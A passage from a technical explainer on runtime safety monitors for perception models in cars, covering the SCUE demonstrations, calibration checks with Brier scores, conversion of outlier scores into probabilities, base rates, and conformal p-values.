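In a second demonstration, published in December 2024, Fraunhofer IESE fitted SCUE to AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, using traffic signs with artificial corruptions. It then scored ten batches of traffic signs and ten batches of house numbers photographed from the street. The second test used YOLO, a model that locates objects in images, to find people. The familiar images came from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and the unfamiliar ones from Cityscapes, a collection of urban street scenes.

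| Task | Images | Lowest score | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading signs | Traffic signs | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Reading signs | House numbers | 0.88 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Finding people | COCO | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Finding people | Cityscapes | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.47 |

We can check the score for house numbers without a published error rate, because a house number isn't one of the 43 kinds of sign. Every answer the classifier gives is therefore wrong, and the right score is 1. The average score was 0.94, which is too low by the equivalent of three images in a batch of 50. That is a good result for a curve fitted to corrupted signs, but house numbers are a very easy case, since a monitor that gave a score of 1 to anything without the outline of a traffic sign would do even better.

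Cityscapes is a more realistic test, because a developer might well equip a car with a person detector trained on everyday photographs. All ten batches scored below 0.5, so the cut-off from the 2023 experiment would accept them all. A cut-off of 0.3 would separate the two collections perfectly, but the developer would have to choose it before seeing the Cityscapes scores.

Fraunhofer IESE attributes the lower scores to the similarity of the two collections. That makes sense for a distance, but an expected error should depend on how well the detector finds people in street scenes. A score of 0.44 is far too high if the detector works well there and dangerously low if it misses most pedestrians. The institute reports no error rates for the batches it scored, so nobody can tell whether the score is right.

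It isn't clear what 0.44 is a share of. A detector can miss a person, mark something that isn't a person, or draw a box in slightly the wrong place. Farhad and colleagues had warned that answers in such tasks don't divide clearly into right and wrong, and that developers would have to adapt the method. Fraunhofer IESE says only that its procedure for finding people is similar to the one for signs.

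The 2024 survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* describes a practical way to judge monitors for detectors by comparing a measure suited to the task, such as average precision, between the images the monitor accepts and those it rejects. This check is possible on Cityscapes because the dataset has labels. With a simple definition of a wrong image, 500 images would be enough to estimate an error rate near 44% to within about four percentage points.

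The demonstration is not an independent replication, because three of SCUE's five authors worked at Fraunhofer IESE. As of October 2026, no other group appears to have published one, although the paper's code and the demonstration are both public. A 2025 follow-up system by Arshadizadeh and colleagues, including SCUE co-author Aslansefat, reads signs from the same benchmark but uses a yes-or-no signal from SafeML instead of SCUE's score.

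### How well unfamiliarity predicts errors

The house-number test shows that SCUE can recognise unfamiliar images. Guérin and colleagues examined how well that ability predicts success at catching errors. They simulated a perfect detector of out-of-distribution images and also ran six real monitors in 54 scenarios, each pairing an unfamiliar dataset with a network. They evaluated every monitor both on whether it rejected unfamiliar images and on whether it rejected wrong answers.

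The two evaluations ranked the monitors differently. Outside-the-Box, a monitor that rejects images whose features fall outside the range seen in training, clearly caught the largest share of wrong answers, but the test with unfamiliar images didn't show this advantage. A developer who chose a monitor by how well it detected unfamiliar images could therefore have picked one that was worse for safety.

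Testing whether a monitor detects the model's errors is better than testing whether it detects unfamiliar images, and it need not take more work. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* points out that researchers use the same datasets for both tests. They only have to change each image's label from "familiar or unfamiliar" to "right or wrong", and they can get the new label by running the model on images whose true answers they have.

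Developers usually fit a monitor to all the training images, including those that the model still gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues also tested leaving these images out. Outside-the-Box then caught 77% of the errors on average instead of 75%, and its precision stayed at about 68%. SafeML's developers could easily try removing misclassified images from the reference sample too.

Those experiments used small images and networks from before 2023. Part of the runway experiment that Dario and colleagues published in 2026 involves no corruption. They tested a detector on 2,212 simulated images of 79 runways that it had not seen in training. The detector made an error on 20.2% of the images, by missing the runway, marking something else or placing its box too inaccurately.

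Besides the monitors based on image properties and on internal features, the experiment included one that checked whether the aircraft's position and angles were inside the operational design domain. Dividing the published figures by the shares of wrong and right answers gives these rejection rates:

| Monitor | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | 23% | 20% |
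| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Internal features | 20% | 8% |
| All three | 48% | 39% |

A monitor that rejected one image in five at random would do almost as well as the one based on image properties. The monitor based on internal features was more useful, because it rejected wrong answers more than twice as often as right ones. Together, the three monitors accepted half of the wrong answers and rejected almost four in ten right ones. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors leave too few usable answers for safety-critical systems.

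Internal features can also be misleading. In the heaviest simulated noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of the images. The feature monitor rejected 46% of the detector's correct answers but only 6% of its wrong ones, which raised the error rate among accepted answers to 89%. This may be because the monitor examines the features of each runway the detector reports, so it has nothing to examine when noise stops the detector from reporting any.

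SCUE compares whole batches and doesn't need a detected object. But it also relies on features from late in the network, and Farhad and colleagues report no results for noise. A developer who expects a noisy camera would have to test SCUE on noisy images.

### Checking whether a score is calibrated

Counts of rejected batches show how a score works at one cut-off. To check whether a score of 0.3 corresponds to 30% wrong answers, developers need labelled test data so they can compare scores with error rates along the whole scale.

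Developers usually check calibration with a reliability diagram. They sort the cases into groups with similar scores, then plot each group's average score on the horizontal axis and its observed error rate on the vertical axis. If the score is calibrated, the points lie near the diagonal. A point above the diagonal means that the group's error rate was higher than its average score. For SCUE, they would give each image the score of its batch and mark the classifier's answer as right or wrong.

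Take an invented test with 100 images. The monitor gives 80 of them a score of 0.05, and the classifier gets 8 of these wrong. It gives the other 20 a score of 0.6, and the classifier gets 10 of these wrong. The diagram has two points:

| Score | Images | Expected errors | Observed errors | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80 | 4 | 8 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 12 | 10 | 0.5 |

The Brier score summarises such a test in one number. It is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right answer as 0. Lower is better. For the example, it is

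(8 × 0.95² + 72 × 0.05² + 10 × 0.4² + 10 × 0.6²)/100 = 0.126

This number mixes several things, so statisticians split it into three parts:

Brier score = variance − resolution + unreliability

- **Variance** depends only on the classifier. The overall error rate is 0.18, so the variance is 0.18 × 0.82 = 0.1476.
- **Resolution** measures how far the groups' error rates differ from the overall rate. Here it is 0.8 × (0.1 − 0.18)² + 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.18)² = 0.0256. More is better.
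- **Unreliability** measures how far the scores differ from the groups' error rates. Here it is 0.8 × (0.05 − 0.1)² + 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.5)² = 0.004. Less is better.

The parts add up to the Brier score, 0.1476 − 0.0256 + 0.004 = 0.126. A monitor that gave every image a score of 0.18 would be perfectly calibrated, so it would look good on a reliability diagram alone. But its resolution would be 0, and it couldn't help a car decide which answers to trust. Its Brier score would be worse, at 0.1476.

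Each group contributes 0.002 to the unreliability, but the first matters more for safety. There the monitor was overconfident. It predicted four errors and there were eight, and the car would have acted on most of those answers. In the second group, the monitor predicted too many errors, which only reduces availability somewhat. Developers should report the overconfident part separately. They also need enough data, because even if a score of 0.05 were correct, 80 images would contain eight or more errors about 5% of the time.

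The house-number test shows why the choice of data matters. Every answer in it is wrong, so there are no right answers to tell apart from the wrong ones, and the variance and resolution are both 0. SCUE's Brier score over the ten batches looks excellent at 0.005, but it comes entirely from overconfidence.

Groß, Kläs and colleagues ran a fuller check on the same traffic-sign benchmark in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023). They used series of ten photographs taken as a car approaches a sign, and added rain, haze, darkness, dirt and other defects in plausible combinations based on German weather records and road locations.

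For each series, a majority vote over the photographs so far decided the sign, which reduced the error rate from 7.9% to 5.6%. The question was how to combine the uncertainties of the single photographs into one for the vote. Groß and colleagues compared several ways, including a model that learned from the whole series:

| Way of combining uncertainties | Brier score | Unreliability | Overconfident part |
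|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply them | 0.0490 | 0.0057 | 0.0056 |
| Take the lowest | 0.0481 | 0.0015 | 0.0002 |
| Take the highest | 0.0588 | 0.0100 | 0.0000005 |
| Learn from the series | 0.0356 | 0.0010 | 0 |

Multiplying two uncertainties of 10% gives 1%, which is right only if the errors are independent. Haze that hides a sign in one photograph usually hides it in the next, so the errors weren't independent, and almost all of this method's unreliability was overconfidence. Taking the highest uncertainty produced almost no overconfidence, since it nearly always overstated the risk. A developer who compared the two methods by Brier score alone would still choose multiplying, and would get about 10,000 times as much overconfidence.

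## Turning outlier scores into probabilities

SCUE gives one number to a whole batch of images, while many outlier detectors score each input separately. Researchers have devised several ways to convert such a score into an "outlier probability" between 0 and 1. An outlier is an input that differs markedly from the rest of the data. It isn't necessarily out-of-distribution, because the training distribution also produces a few very unusual inputs. Most of the conversions express how unusual a score is, not the probability that the input is out-of-distribution.

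### One input or a whole batch

*TSRE* (2025) frames out-of-distribution detection as a hypothesis test on a single input. The null hypothesis is that the input comes from the training distribution, and the detector rejects this hypothesis if some statistic passes a threshold. Such a test can identify a single strange image in a batch, but each decision is based on little evidence.

Suppose the brightness of training images has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and dusk lowers the brightness of every image by 0.5. A single image with a brightness of −0.5 is ordinary, because about 31% of training images are at least as dark. But if 50 independent images average −0.5, that average is 3.5 standard errors below the mean, which would happen by chance in about 2 of 10,000 batches. A batch test therefore detects dusk much more easily than a single-input test does. The single-input test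 is better at detecting one bizarre image among 49 ordinary ones, because replacing one value in 50 changes a feature's Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance by at most 0.02.

### Min-max, Gaussian and gamma scaling

Min-max scaling maps the smallest observed score to 0 and the largest to 1:

value = (s − s_min)/(s_max − s_min)

Min-max scaling, which maps the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1, preserves the ranking but depends entirely on those two scores. Suppose six images have distances of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 from the training data. The image at 10 gets a value of 1 and the image at 5 gets 0.44. If a seventh image, taken with the lens covered, has a distance of 100, the image at 10 drops from 1 to 0.09 and the image at 5 drops from 0.44 to 0.04.

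A common way to limit the effect of extreme scores is to use percentiles as the end points of the scale and clip whatever lies beyond them. *Embeddings based Anomaly Detection for Cleaning Global Crop Type Reference Datasets* (2026) does this, then averages the result with two other scores, one of which depends only on rank. The rank-based score always runs from 0 to 1, so the most unusual sample gets a 1 even in a dataset without errors.

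Kriegel, Kröger and colleagues (2011), in *Interpreting and Unifying Outlier Scores*, proposed fitting a distribution to the scores instead. Gaussian scaling uses their mean μ and standard deviation σ:

value = max(0, erf((s − μ)/(σ√2)))

Here erf is the error function. For a score above the mean, the value is the probability that a normally distributed variable lies closer to its mean than this score does. A score one standard deviation above the mean gets 0.68, and a score two standard deviations above gets 0.95. Every score below the mean gets 0. Kriegel and colleagues call a transformation ranking-stable if a higher score never gets a lower value. Gaussian scaling qualifies because the definition allows ties. They accept losing the order among ordinary inputs to increase the contrast with outliers.

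Gamma scaling suits positive scores with a long upper tail. It works in the same way but uses the cumulative gamma distribution P, with k = μ²/σ² and θ = σ²/μ:

value = max(0, [P(k, s/θ) − P(k, μ/θ)]/[1 − P(k, μ/θ)])

Neither formula accounts for whether the data contain outliers. If the data contain none and the scores are normally distributed, Gaussian scaling gives half the inputs a probability of 0 and spreads the other half evenly between 0 and 1. The average "outlier probability" is then 0.25, when it should be 0.

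The idea is still in use. *Benchmarking Anomaly Detection Across Heterogeneous Cloud Telemetry Datasets* (2026) uses the Gaussian tail to convert errors into "anomaly likelihoods", measured against a window of recent data. It then uses validation data to tune a threshold for the likelihoods.

### Sigmoid and mixture fits

Five years before Kriegel and colleagues, Gao and Tan (2006), in *Converting Output Scores from Outlier Detection Algorithms into Probability Estimates*, tried to estimate a true posterior probability without labels. Their first method assumes an S-shaped curve for a score f:

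P(outlier | f) = 1/(1 + e^(−Af − B))

This form is correct if the scores of outliers and ordinary inputs are both normally distributed with the same spread. It keeps the ranking as long as A is positive. To find A and B, the algorithm provisionally labels each input as an outlier or not, fits the curve to those labels, uses the curve to revise them, and repeats. The labels always divide the scores at a single cut-off, so a steeper curve always fits them better. This may be why Kriegel and colleagues found that the method tends to produce values near 0 and 1.

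The second method fits two distributions, a normal one for the outliers' scores, g(f), and an exponential one for the rest, h(f) = λe^(−λf). It also estimates the share of outliers, α, and combines them using Bayes' rule:

P(outlier | f) = αg(f)/[αg(f) + (1 − α)h(f)]

The argument for a normal distribution is weak. It rests on a theorem that the distance between a uniform and a normal variable is normal, which can't be exactly true because a distance is never negative.

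The mixture can also assign a lower outlier probability to a higher score. A normal distribution eventually falls faster than an exponential one, so the probability decreases as the score rises beyond f = μ + λσ², where μ and σ now describe the outliers' scores. With invented values of α = 0.05, μ = 0.6, σ = 0.1 and λ = 10, a score of 0.7 gives a probability of 93%, but a score of 1.0 gives only 13%, so a monitor using this formula could accept the inputs with the highest scores.

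Gao and Tan tested both methods on six datasets, rejecting every input with an outlier probability above 0.5. They also placed a threshold by eye at the bend in the curve of sorted scores. Both methods beat this threshold on every dataset, with F1 scores of 0.63 to 0.91 for the sigmoid and 0.59 to 0.82 for the mixture, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the threshold. However, the detector's main setting was set to three to five times the true number of outliers, which a user wouldn't know. Without labels, the predicted probabilities were quite far from the observed frequencies. Labelling 10% of the data brought them closer and raised the F1 score on four of the six datasets for each method.

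Kriegel and colleagues compared all these transformations by an error cost, which averages the probability wrongly assigned to ordinary inputs and the probability wrongly withheld from outliers, with equal weight for the two groups. Giving every input the same value costs 50%. The table shows the costs for a detector that uses the distance to the nearest neighbours:

| Data | Min-max | Gaussian | Gamma | Sigmoid | Mixture |
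|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, normal clusters | 20.4% | 3.3% | 4.5% | 9.2% | 15.1% |
| Artificial, uniform clusters | 26.5% | 8.9% | 9.4% | 14.8% | 28.6% |
| Handwritten digits | 30.9% | 12.0% | 13.0% | 18.7% | 24.3% |
| Breast tumours | 30.5% | 14.4% | 15.1% | 17.3% | 15.5% |

Gaussian scaling did best here, though not for every detector. The mixture model often labelled everything or nothing as an outlier. *Class MixtureModelOutlierScaling*, a documentation page for the ELKI data-mining toolkit, similarly warns that the method often mistakenly fits the normal distribution to the ordinary inputs. This isn't independent confirmation, because Kriegel and colleagues helped develop ELKI and used it for their experiments.

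Because the weights are equal, the costs measure contrast rather than calibration, which would require that 30% of the inputs with a value of 0.3 be outliers. Kriegel and colleagues chose this because good calibration alone doesn't make a score useful. The scaled values are good for combining detectors. On a dataset of network intrusions, averaging the scaled scores of four detectors gave an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.910 for their raw scores.

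### Comparing a distance with other distances

The methods so far use only the scores. Muhr, Affenzeller and Küng (2023), in *A Probabilistic Transformation of Distance-Based Outliers*, also use the distances between the reference points, which a nearest-neighbour detector usually computes and then discards. If d is the new input's distance to its neighbours and r is a distance drawn from this collection, then

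value = P(r ≤ d)

A value of 99% means that the distance is among the largest 1% in the collection, not that the input has a 99% probability of being an outlier. The method assumes that the chosen distances are a fair comparison, which is often false when the collection includes every pair of points. Suppose the reference points are the whole numbers from 0 to 10, and a new input is at 13. Its nearest neighbour is 3 away, three times the gap between adjacent reference points. But 27 of the 55 distances between reference points are 3 or less, so the value is only 49%.

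Muhr and colleagues noticed the same problem and suggest comparing with each point's closest neighbours instead. In the example, every distance to a closest neighbour is 1, so the value becomes 1, but an input at 11 would also get 1. The number of neighbours therefore matters a great deal. For one dataset of heart recordings, they got the best contrast with about 90 to 99 neighbours and a cut-off of roughly 95%.

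The transformation never reverses the order of two outlier scores, and it left the AUROC unchanged on 35 tabular datasets. That result follows from the formula, apart from rounding, and doesn't show whether the transformed values match any observed frequency.

### Robust scaling

Like min-max scaling, Gaussian scaling is sensitive to extreme scores, which pull up both the mean and the standard deviation. *Robust Statistical Scaling of Outlier Scores* (Röchner, Marques and colleagues, 2024) keeps the formula but replaces the mean, the standard deviation or both with estimates that a few extreme values barely affect. The median can replace the mean, and one option for the standard deviation is the normalised median absolute deviation (nMAD), which is about 1.48 times the median distance of the scores from their median.

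The table returns to the image at a distance of 10, before and after the covered lens adds a distance of 100:

| Scaling | Without the extreme value | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 1.00 | 0.09 |
| Gaussian, mean and standard deviation | 0.95 | 0 |
| Gaussian, mean and nMAD | 0.99 | 0 |
| Gaussian, median and nMAD | 1.00 | 0.96 |

With the extreme value included, the mean rises to about 18, so ordinary Gaussian scaling treats the image that scored 10 as certainly normal. Only the last version still flags it. All the versions are ranking-stable and assume that the ordinary scores are roughly normally distributed.

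Röchner and colleagues tested ten robust variants on 231 sets of scores, from 11 detectors and 21 datasets. Overall, every variant improved the Brier score for the outliers, partly because any method that raises the values does better on outliers alone. But calibration for the outliers got worse. With equal weight given to outliers and ordinary inputs, and to three aspects of quality, the variant that combines the mean with the nMAD did best. In the table, that variant misses the image with a score of 10, so the best choice on average can still fail when one score is very extreme.

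### The probability of being out-of-distribution

Some recent work on "calibrating" outlier scores doesn't aim to produce probabilities. *Calibrating Tabular Anomaly Detection via Optimal Transport* (2026), for example, adds to each score a term that should be larger for anomalies. This separates anomalies from normal data better, but a given score still has no fixed meaning.

A real probability requires three quantities. Let p_in(x) be the density of in-distribution inputs at x, p_out(x) the density of out-of-distribution inputs there, and α the base rate. Inputs in operation are a mixture of the two kinds, so the total density at x is αp_out(x) + (1 − α)p_in(x). The share of it that comes from out-of-distribution inputs is

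P(OOD | x) = αp_out(x)/[αp_out(x) + (1 − α)p_in(x)]

Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derive this posterior from Bayes' rule. Dividing it by the probability of being in-distribution gives a simpler form:

posterior odds = [α/(1 − α)] × [p_out(x)/p_in(x)]

The evidence from the input enters only through the ratio of the densities, and the base rate multiplies it. The same rule applies to an alarm. If a detector flags 95% of outliers and 5% of normal inputs, a flag multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.05 = 19. For 100,000 inputs, and counting only out-of-distribution inputs as outliers:

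| Base rate | Outliers flagged | Normal inputs flagged | Probability after a flag | Probability without a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 950 | 4,950 | 16% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% | 5% |

The detector is the same in every row. If a developer tested it on equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar images, 95% of its flags would be right, but on a road where 1% of images are unfamiliar, about five in six flags would be false. The probabilities in the table are averages over all flagged inputs, so the probability would be lower for an input scoring just above the threshold and higher for one scoring far above it.

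A wrong base rate doesn't change AUROC, which depends only on how inputs are ranked. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) prove in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the posterior ranks inputs in the same order whatever the base rate is. Researchers can therefore ignore the base rate when they compare detectors by ranking, but it matters when a car acts on the probability itself.

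### Inventing the unknown outliers

The density p_in can be estimated from training data. There are no such data for unforeseen conditions, so developers have to guess p_out. Suppose a feature has a standard normal distribution in the training data, a new input has a value of 3, and the base rate is 1%. Three guesses about the outliers give very different answers:

| Assumed distribution of outliers | p_out at 3 | Probability of being out-of-distribution |
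|---|---|---|
| Normal, centred on 3, standard deviation 1 | 0.399 | 48% |
| Uniform from −10 to 10 | 0.05 | 10% |
| Uniform from −100 to 100 | 0.005 | 1% |

Assuming that outliers are uniformly distributed requires an arbitrary choice of range and scale, so the assumption is less neutral than it looks. For example, outliers spread evenly over brightness are not spread evenly over its logarithm.

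If we only need a ranking, assuming that p_out is constant makes the problem much easier. Järve and colleagues show that ranking inputs by how small p_in is then gives the best possible AUROC. Bitterwolf and colleagues see a similar result as a warning. Ranking by density is equivalent to training a classifier to separate real images from uniform noise, and a classifier trained to tell traffic signs from noise learns little about telling them from house numbers.

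Järve and colleagues reply that the assumption of uniform outliers may suit a network's internal features better than pixels. They estimated the density of such features for two collections of small photographs, one with 10 kinds of object and the other with 100. The model fitted to the 100-kind collection separated the two with an AUROC of only 0.73, while the model fitted to the 10-kind collection reached 0.87. They suspect that the data can always be transformed to make the outliers uniform, but leave the proof to later work.

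Developers can also train a classifier to separate the training data from proxy outliers, which are images that stand in for the unknown ones. The classifier directly estimates the posterior probability that an image is an outlier. This estimate depends on the proportion of proxies used in training, but it is easy to correct for the base rate of outliers in operation. If half of the images used to train the classifier were proxies and it gives 0.95, the odds are 19 to 1. At a base rate of 1%, they fall to 19 to 99, or a probability of 16%.

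No formula corrects for the wrong proxies. When Bitterwolf and colleagues trained several methods the same way on the same proxies, the methods performed similarly, so developers may gain more from better proxies than from another method. Dang and colleagues' threshold experiments gave little reason to expect one set of threats to represent another.

Newer work tries to generate or collect better proxies. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) defines an out-of-distribution input as one whose label doesn't occur in the training data. A foggy stop sign wouldn't qualify, because its label is still "stop". *Anomaly-Free Self-Optimization via AUC Bounds* (2026) notes that different models can score artificial outliers on different scales, which distorts comparisons. It rescales these scores when choosing between models but doesn't change the final scores.

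*OODD* (2025) keeps a dictionary of presumed outliers that changes during operation. Its proof of an improvement requires that a minimum share of the dictionary be genuine outliers. This minimum is one half if the two parts of the method's correction have equal weight. At a base rate of 1%, if the dictionary held everything that the detector in the earlier table flagged, only 16% of its entries would be genuine outliers.

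### Living with an unknown base rate

The base rate can sometimes be estimated from unlabelled inputs. Perini, Bürkner and Klami (2022) wrote in *Estimating the Contamination Factor's Distribution in Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* that no good method had existed for this. They combined the scores of several detectors to estimate a distribution for the share of anomalies in a dataset, instead of a single number. The estimated distributions were well calibrated on 22 datasets, and thresholds based on their means worked better than several alternatives. But each estimate describes only the dataset it was made from, and the base rate for a car may change with the seasons.

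A simpler calculation shows how hard the problem is when outliers are rare. If the detector with rates of 95% and 5% flags 5.9% of all inputs, the base rate must be

α = (0.059 − 0.05)/(0.95 − 0.05) = 1%

With 1,000 independent inputs, this estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points from chance alone, almost as large as the estimate itself. If the detector flags 6% of normal inputs instead of 5%, the formula would give a base rate of 1.1% on a road with no outliers. The calculation also assumes that the detector catches 95% of outliers it has never been tested on.

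Developers can instead report the probability for a range of base rates. If the base rate is between 0.1% and 10%, the probability after a flag is between 2% and 68%. This range is wide, but a decision may depend only on whether the probability exceeds a threshold. If a car should slow down above 20%, for example, the developers only have to judge whether more than about 1.3% of inputs are out-of-distribution. They could also store the factor of 19 and let the car combine it with a base rate for the current weather.

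*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (2026) defines its score as the share of harmless cases that would score at least as high, so developers can fit it without knowing the base rate of harmful cases or what they look like. The score is close to a p-value, so it doesn't give the probability that a particular alarm is false.

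## p-values and conformal guarantees

A p-value requires neither a base rate for outliers nor a guess about what they look like, unlike the posterior probability that an input is out-of-distribution. It can therefore support guarantees about false alarms, but not about missed outliers.

### The bootstrap p-value in SafeML

Since 2021, SafeML has used a bootstrap to check whether chance could explain the distance between a batch and the reference sample. The monitor pools the values of both, draws two new samples of the original sizes from the pool, and measures the distance between them. It repeats this many times, and the p-value is the share of repetitions in which the distance is at least as large as the observed one. If both original samples come from the same distribution, it doesn't matter which of them a value came from, so the observed distance should be typical of the resampled distances.

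For the earlier reference values {1, 2, 3, 4} and batch {3, 4, 5, 6}, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance was 0.5. There are 70 ways to divide the eight pooled values into two groups of four, and the distance is at least 0.5 in 54 of them. The p-value is therefore 54/70, or 0.77, so a distance that looks large is no evidence of a shift. (This exact count uses each value once. A bootstrap that can draw the same value twice would give a somewhat different result.)

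*Keep your Distance* describes a workflow that uses the p-value only to check that the distances are valid, and a separate distance threshold to trigger the alarm. Some distances pass such a check by chance. If an image has 2,700 pixel features and none has changed, about 135 will still have a p-value below 0.05. Arshadizadeh and colleagues instead derive their yes-or-no signal directly from the p-value.

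Like any p-value, this one is calculated by assuming that the batch is in-distribution, so it isn't the probability that the batch is in-distribution. In-distribution batches produce all p-values about equally often, so a batch with a p-value of 0.9 isn't twice as likely to be in-distribution as one with 0.45.

A fixed significance level makes a monitor too sensitive for very large batches, and a p-value used as a score has the same problem. Suppose the reference sample has 100,000 values and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance for one feature is 0.05:

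| Batch size | p-value |
|---|---|
| 50 | almost 1 |
| 500 | 0.17 |
| 2,000 | 0.0001 |

With a large enough batch, the score would indicate near-certain trouble for any real difference, however small.

### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value compares one score with the scores of a calibration set, which doesn't need labels for this purpose:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as extreme)/(n + 1)

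Suppose the calibration set has 99 images and 2 of them have scores at least as extreme as the new image's. The p-value is (1 + 2)/100 = 0.03. The added 1 counts the new image. Without it, an image with a more extreme score than every calibration image would have a p-value of 0, which 99 images can't justify.

The formula assumes exchangeability, meaning that every order of the 100 scores is equally probable. Independent draws from the same distribution are exchangeable. The new image is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at most a 3% chance of being among the three most extreme. In general, a monitor that raises an alarm when p ≤ 0.05 has a false-alarm probability of at most 5%, whatever the model, the score or the distribution of the data.

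The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so developers who want a false-alarm rate of 0.1% need at least 999 calibration scores. The intrusion detectors that use the highest harmless score as their threshold raise an alarm exactly when the p-value reaches this minimum.

Developers should check the direction of the comparison when they implement the p-value. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (Novello, Dalmau and Andeol, 2024) uses scores that are higher for unfamiliar inputs, but its printed formula counts the calibration scores at or below the new score. This formula would give the example image a p-value of 0.98 instead of 0.03, and a program that used it would raise alarms for the most ordinary images.

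The guarantee doesn't limit how many outliers the monitor misses. If the score were a random number, the p-values would still be valid, but the monitor would flag about 5% of ordinary images and outliers alike, missing about 95% of the outliers. Only tests on outliers can show whether a score detects them.

The score can also be the SafeML distance of a whole batch. Developers could measure the distances of 99 ordinary batches from the reference sample and rank each new batch among them. If the calibration batches consist of consecutive frames, as the batches in operation do, the p-value also accounts for the similarity between neighbouring frames, which the usual formulas leave out. The 99 separate batches of 50 images require 4,950 images in total. If all of these were taken in summer, ordinary winter batches are not exchangeable with them, and the limit on false alarms no longer applies.

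### Many inputs, one calibration set

A monitor usually tests many inputs against the same calibration set. If that set contains unusually typical images, every new image will look more extreme than it should. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows that sharing a calibration set makes the p-values positively correlated, and examines which methods of combining them still work.

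Fisher's combination test can exceed its nominal false-alarm rate when the p-values share a calibration set. The test adds up −2 log p over all m images and raises an alarm for the whole batch if the sum is too large for a chi-squared distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. With three times as many test images as calibration images, a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% becomes 20.5% on average, and about 72% or more for the worst tenth of calibration sets. By the same formula, testing 50 images against 1,000 calibration images gives an average rate of 5.4%, so the problem is small for a car with short batches and a large calibration set. Bates and colleagues provide a corrected version of the test.

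The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which flags individual images, remains valid. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest r for which the r-th p-value is at most r × α/m, and flags the r images with the smallest p-values. On average, at most a fraction α of the flagged images are ordinary.

For 50 images and an α of 10%, the limits are 0.002, 0.004, 0.006 and so on. With 99 calibration scores, no p-value can be below 0.01, which is the limit for the fifth image. The procedure therefore flags either no images or at least five, and would miss a bizarre image if it were the only one in the batch. With 499 calibration scores, it could flag a single image.

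The average includes batches with no flags, which count as zero. If 99 in 100 batches contain no outliers, up to 10% of those batches may still have flags, all of them false. Most of the flags a driver sees could then be false even though the guarantee holds.

### One developer, one calibration set

These guarantees are averages over all possible calibration sets, but each developer has only one. If the monitor raises an alarm at p ≤ 0.05, its actual false-alarm rate follows a beta distribution across calibration sets. With 99 calibration scores, the rate exceeds 8% for about 9% of calibration sets. With 999, this almost never happens. Stricter alarm levels require even more data. Bates and colleagues point out that with 1,600 scores, an intended rate of 1% can still exceed 1.5% in practice.

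They therefore propose adjusted p-values, which are slightly larger. With a chosen confidence, such as 90%, the developer's calibration set keeps the false-alarm rate within the intended level, for all levels at once. With 1,000 calibration scores, a p-value of 0.025 rises to about 0.038, and the smallest possible value rises from 0.001 to about 0.0046. The same calculation gives an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate at every threshold on the raw score. These bounds remain valid even if developers compare them before choosing a threshold.

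Novello and colleagues tested the underlying theory on about 530,000 photographs of house numbers. They split the photographs into 53 calibration sets of 10,000 and measured the false-alarm rate for each set on the photographs outside it. The rates varied around the intended 10% almost exactly as the beta distribution predicts.

They then applied the adjustment to benchmark results, replacing each false-alarm rate on the ROC curve with its upper bound to calculate a "conformal AUROC". For 99% confidence, this typically lowered AUROC by one to two percentage points. In one test on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the two best detectors had AUROCs of 93.14% and 93.10%, which fell to 92.25% and 92.19%. The correction was about 20 times as large as the gap between them. Both detectors scored the same images, so the correction doesn't make the ranking wrong, but a lead of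 0.04 points means little. On a second benchmark with mostly smaller test sets, the corrections were larger and varied more.

The detectors date from before 2024, but newer ones would need a similar correction because its size depends mainly on the number of test images. The correction covers only false alarms, so the share of outliers detected is still an uncorrected figure measured on the benchmark's own outliers.

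### Checking again and again

Even a valid p-value leads to many false alarms if the monitor computes it often enough. With independent batches and an alarm level of 5%, the probability of at least one false alarm is 40% after 10 batches and 95% after 60. A car that collects 15 images per batch at 30 frames per second tests 7,200 batches an hour and would raise about 360 false alarms in that time.

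Developers can divide the 5% by the number of tests, but for one hour this gives a level of about 0.000007 per test. A conformal p-value that small would require about 144,000 calibration batches, and the developers would have to know the trip's length in advance. Adding images to one growing batch and recomputing the p-value doesn't help either, because the p-value will eventually fall below any fixed level by chance.

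Betting offers a way to test continuously. The monitor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets, before each observation, that the assumption under test is false. Each bet multiplies the wealth by a number that is never negative and that averages at most 1 if the assumption is true. Statisticians call such a number an e-value. If the assumption is true, the wealth doesn't grow on average, and a process with this property is a supermartingale. (It is a martingale if the average stays exactly the same.)

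If the assumption is true, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ (Ville's inequality). For δ = 0.05, the alarm threshold is 20. The bound holds because if more than one in 20 gamblers could reach 20 and stop there, their average wealth would be above 1, which the rules of the game exclude. The bound covers the entire run, so the monitor can check after every observation.

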